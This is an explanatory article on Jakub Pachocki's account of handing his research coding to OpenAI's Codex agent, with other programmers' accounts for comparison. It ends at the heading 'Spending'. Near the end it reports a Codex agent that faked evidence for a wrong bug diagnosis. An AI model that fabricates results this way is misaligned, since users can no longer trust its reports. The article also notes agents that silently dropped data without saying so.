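# Jakub Pachocki's account of AI taking over his research coding

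## Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's coding agents and the March 2026 interview

Jakub Pachocki is a Polish computer scientist and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In March 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he had stopped typing all of his research code by hand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he said AI now completed experiments in a weekend that would once have taken him a week to code, though he would not yet let it design a whole complex system. His background gives readers reason both to trust his account and to doubt it. He is a former champion programmer who, a year earlier, did not even use autocomplete, but he is also an executive of the company that sells the tool he was praising.

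### Career

Pachocki was born in Gdańsk in 1991 and started out in programming contests, where competitors have a few hours to solve a few precisely stated problems, and a program scores only if it produces the right answers within a time limit. In 2009 he won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the main world contest for school pupils. In 2012 his University of Warsaw team came second in the world finals of the university equivalent, and he won Code Jam, Google's open contest. He then earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, with a thesis on faster algorithms for graph problems and optimization, and did postdoctoral work at Harvard and the Simons Institute.

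Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 that he would replace Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, and credited him with leading the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. He also played a key part in developing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in intermediate text before they answer. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI vice president of research who helped build those models, named Pachocki in an interview as one of the leaders who directed computing power to them at the critical moment. 许 (Xu) summarised the interview for Chinese readers in *前OpenAI研究副总裁*. As chief scientist, Pachocki sets OpenAI's long-term research goals.

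### Research coding, and the system around it

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it were trained on easy texts before hard ones. She writes a script that scores the texts for difficulty and reorders them for training. She starts two training runs on a few hundred chips, identical except that one uses the new order and the other uses the old. At intervals the program measures how well each model predicts text that neither was trained on. A second, shorter script plots the results as two curves. If there is a gap between them, she repeats the test with a larger model, because tricks that help a small model often do nothing for a big one.

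She might come up with the idea in a minute. Most of the remaining human work is research coding, which means writing the scripts, starting the runs and finding out why one crashed overnight. Much of this code is disposable and may never be run again once the plot exists.

A lab's work has other parts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its own researchers use AI, borrows a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases:

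- deciding what to work on
- designing ideas and engineering specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and tests
- analysing the results
- communicating them

The scripts in the example belong to building, running and analysing. The choice to study text order at all belongs to deciding.

Her experiment also runs inside a much larger program, which splits a model across thousands of chips, feeds them data, saves progress, recovers when a chip fails and lets many researchers launch runs without disrupting one another's. Designing this program means choosing the parts and how they fit together, often before most of the code exists, and every later experiment depends on those choices. A bad decision about how the system stores its data can distort results for months before anyone notices, whereas a bad experiment script wastes a run. So a person can sensibly hand over the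 scripts and keep the design, which is roughly the division Pachocki made in March.

### From Vim to coding agents

Pachocki used to code in Vim, a text editor controlled entirely from the keyboard. Vim lets a practised user navigate and edit text very quickly, but the programmer still has to work out every line of code.

Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. The programmer still decides what comes next and sees each piece of code as it arrives.

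A user gives a coding agent a whole task, described in words, instead of working line by line. The agent then writes, runs and corrects code over many steps by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains the simple loop behind this in detail. An ordinary program, the "harness", sits between the user and the language model. It sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of available tools, and a description of the working folder and what the agent may change there. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

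In the text-order experiment, for example, the model's first few tool calls might open the training code. Another might edit it, and the next might run a short test that fails with an error. The error text is then part of the prompt, so the model can correct the mistake in its next output. This cycle continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

The coding agent's loop ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in the loop itself establishes that the work is right. Good tests help, but a research script can pass every test and still compare the wrong two things.

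The loop also explains why long jobs are hard. The harness sends the whole history back at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. If each step adds k tokens (the word fragments that models process), then after n steps the harness has sent about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. With 1,000 tokens a step and 200 steps, that is about 20 million tokens, of which only 200,000 were new. OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by caching. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so the server can reuse its earlier calculations, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. Even with caching, the history can still fill the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. When a conversation passes a set limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues. An agent that works through a weekend probably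 does this many times, and may lose some detail each time.

Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, has described what this looks like in a lab, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog in February. When D'Oosterlinck wants a one-off experiment in a part of the code he does not know, he has the agent search the company's chat channels, read the relevant discussions, fetch other people's experimental versions of the code and pick out the useful changes. It compiles notes with links to where it found everything. Then it sets up the experiment and makes "hyperparameter decisions I couldn't possibly make without much more effort". Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of data. So even in a task that sounds like typing, the agent is taking over some of the judgement. (D'Oosterlinck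 gave his piece the title *I spent $10,000 to automate my research at OpenAI with Codex*, so he is hardly a typical user.)

Software that tunes AI models automatically predates coding agents. Older methods, known as AutoML, also run experiments in a loop, but they tend to pick the next change at random or by imitating evolution. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, defended his own project, autoresearch, against comparisons with AutoML. Autoresearch uses an agent that can read research papers, form a hypothesis and rewrite the training code to test it. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy called one older technique "totally useless by comparison". He was judging his own work, but the methods do differ, because a search over preset options can't find a change that nobody listed.

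### Codex in March 2026

Pachocki was talking about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a name that covers several products. OpenAI released a command-line version in April 2025 and a cloud version, inside ChatGPT, the following month. *Your Robot Dev Team*, a newsletter item on the May launch, describes agents that write code, run tests and fix bugs in parallel. Two members of the Codex team said at the time that the agent could work alone for up to 30 minutes and return a complete proposed change to a codebase. They also said that they had trained it beyond contest-style problems to handle the messier needs of real software, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. Ten months later Pachocki was describing experiments that took a weekend. Running time is a poor measure of achievement, since an agent can spend two days making no progress, but people had become willing to leave agents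 running for much longer.

*OpenAI Codex (AI agent)*, an encyclopedia entry from March 2026, lists four ways to use Codex: the web, the command line, code editors and a desktop app. The MIT Technology Review article dates the release of Codex to January 2026, but that date seems to refer to the desktop app, because the agent had come out eight months earlier.

The model inside Codex changes more often than the harness around it. On 5 March, fifteen days before the interview appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which had a context window of one million tokens, and made it available in Codex. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, noted that this general-purpose model beat OpenAI's coding specialist, GPT-5.3-Codex, on all the relevant benchmarks, and wondered whether the company had merged its coding models into the main line. Pachocki may have been using something newer than these public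 models, since OpenAI's staff work with models before their release.

### The two targets and the interview

OpenAI had been talking about automating research for some time before it set dates. In September 2025, on the podcast *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* from the investment firm a16z, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed an automated researcher that could generate new ideas. On 28 October 2025, in a livestream where Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions from the public, OpenAI said it would have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki gave this "very specific prediction", according to The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?*. The same article links the plan to OpenAI's heavy investment in coding, because a model that can write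 code and run experiments can do part of the work of making the next model. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement once AI does a growing share of the work that produces better AI.

The "automated AI researcher" is a machine, which Pachocki told viewers was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman preferred setting a dated goal to arguing again over the meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* shows that he declined to give a definition of the term that would satisfy everyone. He also wrote that day that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that OpenAI might "totally fail".

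The description of the intern has changed over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described it, in October 2025, as a system that would significantly speed up human researchers. In the March interview, Pachocki described a system to which one can delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither of the later versions specifies how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have along the way, so an agent could meet the definition whether it finishes one three-day task in four or nearly all of them.

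The 2028 goal is more ambitious and even less exact. OpenAI plans to build a system of many agents that carries out research projects with much less human direction. Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, interviewed Pachocki about this plan in March 2026 and published his article that same week, on 20 March. Heaven (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. To pursue it, the company would bring together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The system would take on problems too large or complex for people in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, and even business and policy.

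In the interview, Pachocki described Codex as a very early version of the AI researcher and expected it to get "fundamentally better". The main thing to improve was how long it could work with little guidance. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI with no tie to OpenAI, told Heaven that people in the field hoped for similar success in other sciences largely because coding agents had done so well. That success explains their interest more than it shows that the approach will work elsewhere. Programmers can see within minutes whether code runs, whereas testing a hypothesis in biology may take months in a laboratory.

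Pachocki expected people to stay in charge and set the goals, but he also imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", and eventually data centers that do the work of entire companies with a handful of people. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, he told Heaven that this would create "extremely concentrated power that's in some ways unprecedented". Unlike most of the interview, which was about machines that did not exist yet, his remarks about his own coding described something he had already seen happen.

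## What Pachocki said about his own coding, claim by claim

Pachocki makes six claims about his own coding in a few sentences of Heaven's article. Together they resemble a medical case report, which describes what happened to one patient. A good case report can show that something happens, but not how often or to whom. OpenAI could check some of the claims against its own records, but one is so vague that almost any evidence would fit it.

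### Vim and no autocomplete

Pachocki said that a year earlier he had typed everything in Vim, without even autocomplete. "I'm very pedantic about my code," he explained, as quoted by The Decoder. Pedantry helps in research because many mistakes in an experiment produce no error message. Pachocki was one of two OpenAI guests on the a16z podcast in September 2025, and one of them said that silly bugs can sit in the software for months and invalidate every experiment without anyone knowing. Someone who types each line has at least a chance of noticing such a bug. Pachocki did not say whether he still reads all of the code now that an agent writes it.

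The podcast also helps to date his change of habit. The guests recorded it on the day OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, and a16z published it on 25 September. One guest said that he had historically been "extremely reluctant to use any sort of tools" and had used little besides Vim. Both guests' words appear under Chen's name in the transcript, but this history matches the one Pachocki gave in March. The guest said that with the latest tools, "like GPT-5", he had come to feel that this was "no longer the way". As an example, he said the model could do a refactor across 30 files almost perfectly in about 15 minutes.

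So Pachocki had changed his mind at least six months before the March interview. The Decoder writes that the latest models won him over, which readers could easily take to mean that winter's models. If "a year ago" is roughly right, he stopped typing everything by hand sometime between March and September 2025. The only model he named is GPT-5, which came out in August.

By March, the jobs he described were much larger. A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does, so the new version can be tested against the old one. A new experiment has no old version to test against, and a wrong result can look just like a surprising discovery. Delegating experiments therefore takes more trust than delegating refactors, even when both involve the same amount of typing. In September he still placed the tools in an "uncanny valley", a phrase that usually describes robots that unsettle people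 by looking almost human. He felt he had to use them because they were so good at so many things, but they were not quite as good as a coworker.

OpenAI could easily confirm this first claim by comparing Pachocki's code changes from early 2025 with later ones, since software teams keep a dated history of every change. He also told much the same story twice, six months apart, so there is little reason to doubt it.

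### A week of coding in a weekend

Pachocki said he can have Codex run experiments in a weekend that "would have taken me like a week to code". Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, carries the full quotation. The words "would have" make the week an estimate of work he never did. The Decoder instead describes experiments that "used to eat up a full week of coding", which sounds like a record of past work.

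He also compares different tasks. The week is for writing code, while the weekend is for running experiments, which presumably includes writing the code, training the models and testing them. If training took one of the weekend's two days, the agent had only the other for coding.

Pachocki did not say which experiments he meant, how often he delegates one, how much checking he does or how many attempts fail, so any figure for the time saved rests on assumptions. Finishing five working days' work in a two-day weekend is a 2.5-fold speed-up in elapsed time. If the agent runs around the clock, however, it works for 48 hours, more than the 40 Pachocki would work in five eight-hour days. In that case it finishes sooner because it works through the nights, and it does so on days when he might not have worked at all.

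The saving in human hours could be much larger. If the week of coding is 40 hours and Pachocki spends two hours writing instructions and checking the result, his labour falls by a factor of 20. But the two hours are a guess. If he needs an eight-hour day to satisfy himself that the experiment is sound, his labour falls by a factor of five.

Both figures assume that the agent always succeeds. Suppose instead that when it fails, Pachocki loses the hours he has put in and then writes the code himself. Call the hours he spends on each delegated task *c*, and the unassisted success rate (the share of delegated tasks that the agent completes without a person stepping in) *p*. His expected cost per experiment is then *c* + 40(1 − *p*) hours, which gives these speed-ups in human hours:

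| Unassisted success rate | Two hours of instructing and checking | Eight hours of instructing and checking |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

One failure in ten cuts the factor of 20 by two-thirds. Real failures may waste less time than this, since a script that nearly works might take an hour to repair. They may also waste far more, if he does not notice them and plans the next month's work around a false result.

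Counting each experiment as a week saved can also overstate the gain, because Pachocki might not have spent a week on it otherwise. Suppose the result was worth only ten hours of his time. Without an agent, he would have skipped the experiment. With one, he spends two hours and gains the equivalent of eight, whereas the simple calculation gives 38. If he delegates ten experiments and would have coded only one of them by hand, he gains 38 hours on that one and eight on each of the others, or 110 in all. Counting a week for every experiment would give 380.

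This is probably common, because people run more experiments when experiments take less work, and the extra ones tend to be those that were not worth a week. Some of them will matter more than anyone expected, and for those ten hours is too low a value.

Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding and an agent cuts that to one hour, the same work takes 21 hours. A 20-fold speedup in coding therefore makes the researcher about 1.9 times faster overall.

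Pachocki appeared on Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), a podcast episode from the investment firm Redpoint released on 9 April. The host put OpenAI's September target about six months away, so the two men probably spoke in March. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of the same title, Pachocki said that models able to "work autonomously for a couple of days" were not very far off, which raises a question about the weekend itself.

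If such models were still to come, it is unclear how an agent ran his experiments over a weekend. He may have checked in now and then to correct it, or it may have spent most of the two days waiting for training runs to finish. He may also have had vaguer and more demanding tasks in mind on the podcast. If he did correct the agent, he worked for part of the weekend, and those hours belong in the calculation.

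Pachocki could settle most of this by keeping a log. Before delegating each task, he would estimate how long the coding would take by hand, and afterward he would record the hours he spent and whether the result proved correct. It would be even better if he coded a random selection of the tasks himself, because programmers in controlled trials have misjudged how much time AI saved them.

### "Hard to argue with"

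After seeing an agent do a week's work, Pachocki said, "that's hard to argue with." He was explaining what changed his mind. His remark is also a good answer to someone who thinks agents can't do such work, since a single real success is enough to disprove that.

Pachocki's story is much better evidence that an agent can complete a weekend-sized task than that it usually does. If an agent had an independent one-in-five chance of succeeding at each such task, someone who gave it ten would still have an 89% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Most regular users of a fairly unreliable agent would therefore have a story like Pachocki's, and they would probably remember the success longer than the failures.

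He did not identify the experiment that impressed him. If OpenAI published one such case in full, with the instructions, the code, his corrections and the result, other researchers could judge whether it was a week's work. They would still need to see the failures from the same period to know how typical it was.

### The work he kept for himself

Pachocki said that, for complex systems, he would not let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing". This concerns what he would trust an agent to do alone, and doesn't rule out letting an agent propose a design that he then corrects. He did not say whether he had tried handing over a whole design or, if he had, what went wrong.

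He gave some of his reasoning on the Redpoint podcast. He said that a person still has to supervise when building something larger, and needs an overarching vision to recognise which building blocks fit together. He also thought it easier to tell whether someone has solved a maths problem than whether they have written good software. In the Transcript Desk's version, he explains that one can evaluate contest programming, but that most programming depends on whether "the abstractions are right" (whether each part of a program can use the others without knowing their details) and whether the code handles unusual cases.

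D'Oosterlinck's experiment showed that agents already do more than type out code. On Redpoint's podcast Unsupervised Learning, Pachocki credited GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, with some minor but "quite impactful" ideas for the company's research. He expected that systems would soon be able to carry out a particular idea for improving a model, but he did not expect that year's systems to succeed if simply told to improve the model. His expectations therefore depended on how much of the problem a person had already specified and how long the system had to keep its work coherent.

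His refusal is good evidence about his own practice but weaker evidence about what agents can do, because a careful engineer may refuse to delegate work that an agent would have done well. The direct test is to let agents design large systems and see how well they work as people use and change them.

### Managing a group of agents

The fifth claim is about OpenAI as a whole. Hvylya quotes Pachocki as saying, "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore. Instead ..." He added that jobs there were totally different from a year before.

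Taken literally, the first sentence allows for a lot of editing, since a person who edits code for five hours a day does not do it all the time. Most readers will take it to mean that people have more or less stopped. Pachocki was more measured on the Redpoint podcast, where he said that OpenAI used Codex for "the majority of actual coding" and that the act of programming had changed quite a bit for most people. A majority could be 55% or 95%, and he did not say whether he was counting lines of code, finished changes or hours of work. The share can differ greatly between these measures, because an agent can produce thousands of lines in the time a person takes to fix one important line.

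Hvylya also reports that most of OpenAI's technical staff use Codex. This is a different measure again, since it would include someone who asks an agent one question a week, which is far from managing a group.

Pachocki gave no figure for the size of a typical group. On the earlier assumption of two hours per experiment, one person could manage 20 experiments in a 40-hour week, or five if each took eight hours of checking. Either way, the person would have time for almost nothing else, and would need enough chips and enough ideas worth testing.

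This claim, unlike his impressions of his own work, describes something that a company's computers record automatically. Usage logs can show how many agents each person runs and what share of code changes agents write, and OpenAI published measurements of this kind in September 2026. Logs are less useful for judging whether people understand and check what their agents produce.

### The person and the task

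Pachocki also said, in The Decoder's paraphrase, that the tools' usefulness depends on the developer and the task. This is surely true, but nearly any result would be consistent with it. It holds if one programmer gets twice as much done and another gets slower, or if everyone gains by slightly different amounts. To make the claim testable, he would have had to say who benefits least, or on which tasks.

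Pachocki's expertise is a reason not to generalise from his own case. An expert who can quickly spot a flawed comparison spends less time checking than a beginner, and checking time has a large effect on how much time an agent saves. But he may also lose more by using an agent, because he could have written good code himself. On the Redpoint podcast he said that people already don't need much experience to supervise an agent for many kinds of output. He made an exception for larger projects, where his own experience would presumably matter most.

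### How far to trust him

Pachocki's contest record and his years at OpenAI make him unusually well placed to judge code. He had also refused autocomplete for years, so he must have found something useful in the new tools to change his mind. Praise from enthusiasts is weaker evidence, because they often announce that a new tool has changed everything. His account is also consistent over time. In September 2025 he was already using the tools but still had reservations, so it is unlikely that he invented a conversion for the March interview.

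He also volunteered that the agent could not yet design a complex system. This counts in his favour, but less than it might seem to, because the admission did OpenAI little harm. He made it in March 2026, and the company had set March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher.

Pachocki praised Codex at a time when OpenAI had a growing commercial interest in getting programmers to use it. On the Redpoint podcast, the host pointed out that Anthropic had entered the coding tools market early and done well. Pachocki replied that coding products had been secondary to OpenAI's main priorities, and that the company had recently refocused.

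His own reputation was at stake too. In OpenAI's August 2025 podcast *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, he called the automated researcher a priority. Two months later he publicly set dates for it, and by the following spring he was citing the growth of coding tools as a signal that OpenAI was on track. He may be sincere, but people who have bet years of work on an outcome tend to notice the evidence for it.

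Pachocki's job is to set a company's research goals, so he may write much less code than the researchers who work for him. If so, his experience covers fewer tasks than theirs, and probably fewer of the dull ones. Unlike most programmers, he also has access to unreleased models and a great many chips.

Finally, he tends to recall striking cases and measure them by how long the work would have taken him. On the Redpoint podcast, he described a set of unpublished maths problems that OpenAI had tried on a new model. He said he had seen the model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to reach in a week or two. One of the problems came from the field of his doctorate, so he was a good judge of the ideas. But as with the weekend experiments, he was comparing a success he had seen with an estimate of his own time.

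## Similar and dissenting accounts from other researchers and engineers

On 20 March 2026, the day Heaven's article appeared, the podcast No Priors released an interview with Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher who made autoresearch. Karpathy, who was working independently and had no coding agent to sell, said he thought he had not typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports a story he told in February that resembles Pachocki's account of his weekend. An agent built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, and Karpathy estimated that the job would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier, just as Pachocki's week was an estimate.

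### When the change came, and with which models

In *LLM Coding Notes*, a post from 26 January, Karpathy (2026) estimated that in November he did about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete and 20% with agents. In December those shares were reversed. He thought Claude and Codex had crossed a threshold that month.

Karpathy's change of mind was less dramatic than it looks. In October 2025 he had said of AI agents that "they just don't work", a remark highlighted in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, but he was talking about more than coding. Companies were pitching agents as digital workers that could also search the internet and operate business software (Fortune, 2025). By November, according to his own figures, agents were already doing a fifth of his coding.

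Boris Cherny heads Claude Code, Anthropic's competitor to Codex, so he has at least as much reason as Pachocki to praise his own product. In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted him as saying that he had landed 259 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in thirty days, and that Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5 had written every line. In March Cherny said he had written no code since November, according to Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026). In June he told Fortune (2026) that he thought it had been eight months, which would put the change in October, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. People evidently remember these dates only roughly, which is a reason to treat Pachocki's "a year ago" as approximate too.

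Programmers outside the AI companies date the change to the same months. Capella Sánchez (2026), in *Writing code by hand is over, forever*, wrote that he had coded every day for 18 years and stopped almost overnight. With Opus 4.5, explaining what he wanted became faster than writing it. The change took longer for Jason McCreary, who has programmed for 25 years and also offers courses. He began using AI seriously in late 2025, and by the following spring it was writing most of his code.

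Better models are the obvious explanation for so many changes in late 2025, but a wave of excited posts could also have caused them. Dan Luu's experience helps separate the two explanations. He wrote in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that he had read little social media for a few years and had no idea what was going on in the tech world, yet he too had been using AI fairly heavily since November. He probably did not get the idea from Karpathy, though he is only one person.

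Pachocki was a little ahead of most of them. He had already given up his old coding habits by September 2025, with GPT-5, when Karpathy was still writing most of his code by hand. Pachocki's early access to OpenAI's models may explain the gap, or he may have started with easier tasks, since the example he gave that month was a refactor.

### What they handed over and what they kept

In *I don't write code anymore*, McCreary (2026) describes handing his coding over to AI in stages. At first he let AI write short, tedious snippets in isolation and copied them over himself. In early 2026 he wrote the tests and told the AI to make them pass. By spring the AI was writing the tests too, and he reviewed them before it wrote the code. By October it was also reviewing the changes, and he barely looked at code.

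McCreary began with work he could check easily, as Pachocki seems to have done. By October McCreary had AI "do everything", whereas Pachocki in March was still designing complex systems himself.

Michael Bolin, the OpenAI engineer who explained the Codex loop, is closer to Pachocki on this. In an interview from around March 2026, transcribed by Versolexis, he estimated that models wrote 80 to 90% of his code. He still wrote more of the sandboxing by hand because he wanted to be really sure that the code keeping an agent within the user's limits was correct. Sometimes he also wrote the groundwork, including the pieces he had strong feelings about, and let the agent fill in the rest. He read whatever code went into Codex, but not the code of throwaway prototypes.

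Two of Bolin's colleagues delegated even more. In February 2026 Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the Codex desktop app, said that 99% of the code he wrote went through it. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, replied "Same," according to the transcript of Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*. Sottiaux had an agent pick a random file several times a day and look for a subtle bug to fix. He saw the human role as steering and supervising. Their figures are not very surprising, since by Ambrosino's account the team had decided not to release the app unless its members used it for all their work.

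Cherny still defines problems and reviews what the agents produce, according to *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu, 2026). It is hard to know how thorough his reviews can be. In January, he said that he had shipped 27 pull requests in one day (Fortune, 2026), which in an eight-hour day leaves about 18 minutes for each, including the time to describe the task. He has said that coding is effectively "solved", but Platformer notes that he meant the kind of work he does.

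Karpathy said that research can be automated only if the results can be evaluated, which he tied to whether a program can measure them. On No Priors, in a transcript published by Versolexis, he said that he had tuned the training code for a small language model by hand, drawing on two decades of experience, and thought it was in good shape. He then left the autoresearch agent running on it overnight. It found that he had forgotten to apply weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, to one part of the model, and it found better settings for the algorithm that updates the model during training. The agent could do this because every change produced a score. "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it," he said. Pachocki gave a similar reason for holding back on letting AI handle design.

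Karpathy also kept the job of watching the agents. In January he complained of "subtle conceptual errors" and of models that wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Much newer models still make mistakes without reporting them. *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Karpathy spent seven hours with Claude Opus 5.5 building a map of the United States from the data of 31 federal agencies. The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and silently left out a few states and territories. A missing state is easy to spot on a map, but if an agent dropped the same share of the data from a training experiment, the researcher might see only a slightly odd curve.

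### Programmers who went back

In *I'm done using AI*, Brett Codes (2026), a programmer of 20 years, announced in August that he was giving up agents after a year of using them in earnest. He had started out much as Pachocki did. He worked in Neovim, a modern version of Vim, found AI autocomplete distracting and thought he was fast enough already. He gave up agents because of the harm to the environment, to society and to his own mental health. These reasons don't contradict Pachocki's account, since an agent could do a week's coding in a weekend and still cause those harms.

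A more direct objection is that relying on AI erodes skill. *One month without AI* (Bustikiller, 2026) describes a developer who came to think that using agents at work was making him lazy and worse at his job. He had once believed in writing tests before code, but he let AI write both and stopped caring because it felt so fast. Karpathy said in January that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading, though he has no wish to go back. If they are right, this matters for Pachocki too, because the person who remains responsible for the design has to stay good enough to judge it.

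In his personal projects, Ankur Sethi lets AI show him code but not edit files, and he types in every change himself so that he understands it. In *Prevent cognitive debt by manually retyping LLM-generated code*, Sethi (2026) guesses that this makes him twice as fast as he would be without AI, rather than ten times as fast. Both numbers are only his impression, but he was willing to give up most of the speedup he thought he could have.

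Others went back because the code was bad. Willison's *After months of coding with LLMs* recounts how Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer, inspected a system in May 2025 that he had been rewriting with Claude and the AI editor Cursor. He found two files in the same folder doing nearly the same job in inconsistent ways. The languages and tools were new to Fortin, and he used older models than the ones that won over Karpathy and Capella Sánchez, so his case is weak evidence about AI coding in 2026.

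The developer of k10s, a program for monitoring clusters of Nvidia chips, had a similar disappointment a year later. He archived the project after seven months and 234 commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude. In a passage quoted on Hacker News (2026), he says he now does the design work by hand "before any code gets written", because the AI kept getting the architecture wrong. He decides how the parts will communicate and which part owns which data, and only then writes a prompt. This approach is very close to the one Pachocki already used, although EasyTool's *Going Back to Writing Code by Hand* (2026) presents the change as a return to manual coding.

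Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher outside the big labs, is undecided about AI coding. In a conversation hosted by Solve.it, he compared it to a slot machine, because users have an "illusion of control" over what comes out. He did not know whether to bet his company's product on code that no one understands. Solve.it is his company's coding tool, so he has an interest in the question.

### What so many accounts can show

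These accounts show that Pachocki's change was not a personal quirk and that people outside OpenAI report similar changes. They also resolve one doubt about his case, that it might have depended on his access to unreleased models and many chips. Capella Sánchez's colleagues at the software company Filestage each have a $20-a-month subscription to a tool of their choice. Weekend-long training experiments, however, need hardware that most programmers don't have.

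Readers can't estimate the average gain from these accounts. Suppose that agents transform the work of 10,000 programmers out of 100,000, and that one in a hundred of those 10,000 writes about it, compared with one in a thousand of the other 90,000. Readers will then find 100 enthusiastic posts and 90 others, and may conclude that agents have transformed most programmers' work. Dissenters write dramatic posts too, so the people most likely to be missing are those who found agents mildly useful and had little to report.

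These accounts are also limited by who their writers know. Russo (2026), an engineering lead at the AI video company HeyGen in San Francisco, says in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* that he no longer codes by hand and doesn't personally know anyone who does.

The writers also influence one another. Cherny made his January claim in reply to Karpathy. Addy Osmani then quoted both men in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, though he suspected that the change applied more to new or personal projects than to existing software. McCreary cites a well-known programmer's announcement that he was "pencils down" on writing code by hand. Karpathy said on No Priors that he saw people on Twitter doing all kinds of things with agents and felt extremely nervous if he was not at the forefront. Someone who feels that way is likely to use agents more, and may also describe the results more favorably.

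On the same podcast, Karpathy also said that people inside AI labs have a huge financial incentive and feel pressure about what they can say. Two months later he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up the company's research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). His statements from January to March are therefore better evidence than anything he has said since, although he had already told the host that he might like to spend some time at a lab.

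Even people sincerely won over by coding agents can judge them generously. Luu once asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It named several wrong ones, then made a convincing video of the bug appearing after one of them. When Luu tried to reproduce this by hand, he discovered that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake it. Its next answer was correct, and Luu considered the whole episode a huge time saver and began using agents more. He may well be right about the time saved, but his enthusiasm is not evidence that the agent was reliable.

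Most of the numbers in these accounts measure something other than time saved. Cherny said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, but about five weeks later, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), he put the average at about 80%. Either figure is compatible with a large or small gain. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, predicted at a conference in July 2026 that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex as the company spends on hiring them. If this spending forecast comes true, the company will pay roughly twice as much per researcher, and each would have to produce about twice as much for the spending to break even.

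The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated in his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that coding and debugging were only about a third of software work to begin with. If so, eliminating coding time would let a programmer finish the same work at most 1.5 times as fast. Some of the remaining work may even grow. Eisele says in *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents* (2026) that he now attempts experiments he would have avoided a year ago, and that each new prototype is one more thing to test, review and understand.

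Capella Sánchez gives figures, which are firmer evidence than impressions. His team went from about 200 merged pull requests a month to about 300, with no rise in bug reports. But he published the figures because he was pleased with them, and a team that had seen no change would have had little reason to publish its own. Estimating the average effect requires choosing the programmers before knowing their results.

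## OpenAI's records of how its researchers use coding agents

OpenAI's own records have less of this problem, because they cover almost everyone in its research organisation, not just people with a striking experience to report. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI released *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", and on 18 November it released *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Pachocki had described in March how his own work had changed, and the two reports measure how much his colleagues used agents, what they used them for and how often the agents succeeded.

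In these reports, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, some of whom may write little code. The figures also miss some usage because the staff's tools change quickly.

### Spending

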